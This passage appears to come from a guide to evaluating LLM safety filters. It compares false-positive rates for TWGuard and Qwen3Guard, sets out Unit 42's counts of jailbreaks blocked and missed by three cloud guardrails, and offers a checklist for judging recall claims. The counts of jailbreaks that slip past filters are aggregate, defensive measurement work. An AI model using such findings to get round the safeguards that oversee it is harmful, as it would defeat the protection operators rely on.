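Researchers at Chunghwa Telecom's laboratories in Taiwan report the FPR in *TWGuard* because they found from experience in the field that false positives can badly degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Their filter has an FPR of 0.2% on prompts taken from Taiwanese chatbot logs and a web forum, compared with 3.9% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, a difference they describe as a 94.9% reduction.

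The test had 532 harmless prompts, so 0.2% is one mistake and 3.9% is 21. The Wilson intervals are 0.03% to 1.1% and 2.6% to 6.0%. They don't overlap, so TWGuard does block fewer of these prompts, but with one more mistake, the reduction would have been about 90%. If 1% of prompts are harmful, TWGuard's precision could be anywhere from 47% to 97%. The harmless prompts are also easier to classify than real traffic, because they came from texts that an automatic screen had rated low in toxicity.

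Of Qwen3Guard's 21 mistakes, 18 concerned politics. One involved a request to write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. A team couldn't learn of a pattern like this from any score, but could find it in an hour by reading its filter's mistakes.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms before March 2025. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. It set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The results for the filters that read prompts were:

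| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Net effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) | +53 |
| 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) | +90 |
| 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) | +80 |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. Few customers would want that trade. However, the table gives results at only one setting per platform, and Platform 3 might do well at a less strict one.

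Because Unit 42 published counts, readers can check them. The report lists 65 of the 123 jailbreaks as blocked by Platform 1 and 51 as getting past it, which leaves seven unaccounted for. The counts also help readers judge how much the filters added. When Unit 42 switched off the filters on prompts, the model behind all three platforms refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks on its own. Of the 51 that got past Platform 1's filter, only five led to a harmful answer.

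### Missed harm that nobody reports

A deployed filter logs everything it blocks, so staff can review those items and count the mistakes. Harmful items that it misses look like ordinary traffic, and attackers have no reason to report them. Production data can therefore give a good estimate of the FPR but very little information about recall.

Random checks of the unblocked items rarely solve this. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of them. About one in 10,000 of the messages it lets through is then harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. A reviewer who mislabels one harmless message in 1,000 would also wrongly mark about 30 of those messages as harmful.

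Reviewing the items just below the threshold takes much less work, but it misses attacks that score far below it. A second filter can help if it makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two similar classifiers agreed more closely than those of a classifier and a probe, so two filters of the same type would tend to miss the same attacks. The most direct check is to send known attacks through the live system at regular intervals and count how many it blocks, which measures recall on the attacks that the team thought of.

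Wrong blocks can also go unreported. Some users rephrase their request and others leave, so the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes. A shadow deployment doesn't block anything, so it can't show how users would react or how attackers would adapt.

A change in the flag rate can also have several causes. If the rate doubles in a week, there may be more attacks, or users may have started asking about a topic that the filter wrongly flags. Running a fixed set of labelled items through the filter every week shows whether the filter itself has changed, and reading a sample of the new flags usually shows whether they are attacks or false positives.

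### A checklist for someone else's number

Harsh and colleagues report that Qwen Guard has the highest recall of 14 open-source filters, at 84.0%. The right-hand column applies each question to that claim:

| Question | Answer for the 84.0% |
|---|---|
| Which errors does the number count? | Only misses. The published precision and class sizes imply an FPR of about 46%. |
| What would a filter that blocks everything get? | 100%. Its F1 would be 71%, higher than those of 8 of the 14 filters. |
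| How many items of each class are there? | 43,393 harmful and 35,938 harmless, so chance moves either rate by only about half a point. |
| Where do the harmless items come from? | All from one collection of web text, with no ordinary chatbot requests. |
| Who drew the line between harmful and harmless? | For most items, a toxicity score with a cutoff of 0.5. Moving it to 0.7 cuts Qwen Guard's precision from 69% to 34%. |
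| Which threshold or setting produced the number? | The one that blocks "controversial" texts. Letting them through lowers recall to 46.8% and the rank from first to tenth. |
| What happened to unusable verdicts? | The evaluators left them out. |
| Where is the filter weakest? | It catches 73% of threats, and 55% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, one of the four source datasets. |
| What would precision be on real traffic? | At a 1% base rate, about 1.8%, or 54 wrong blocks for every harmful text caught. |

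The claim already rests on a large enough sample, so a larger test of the same kind would add nothing. A team considering Qwen Guard would learn more by running it in both modes on a few thousand of its own harmless messages, where the false-positive rate could be far below 46%.
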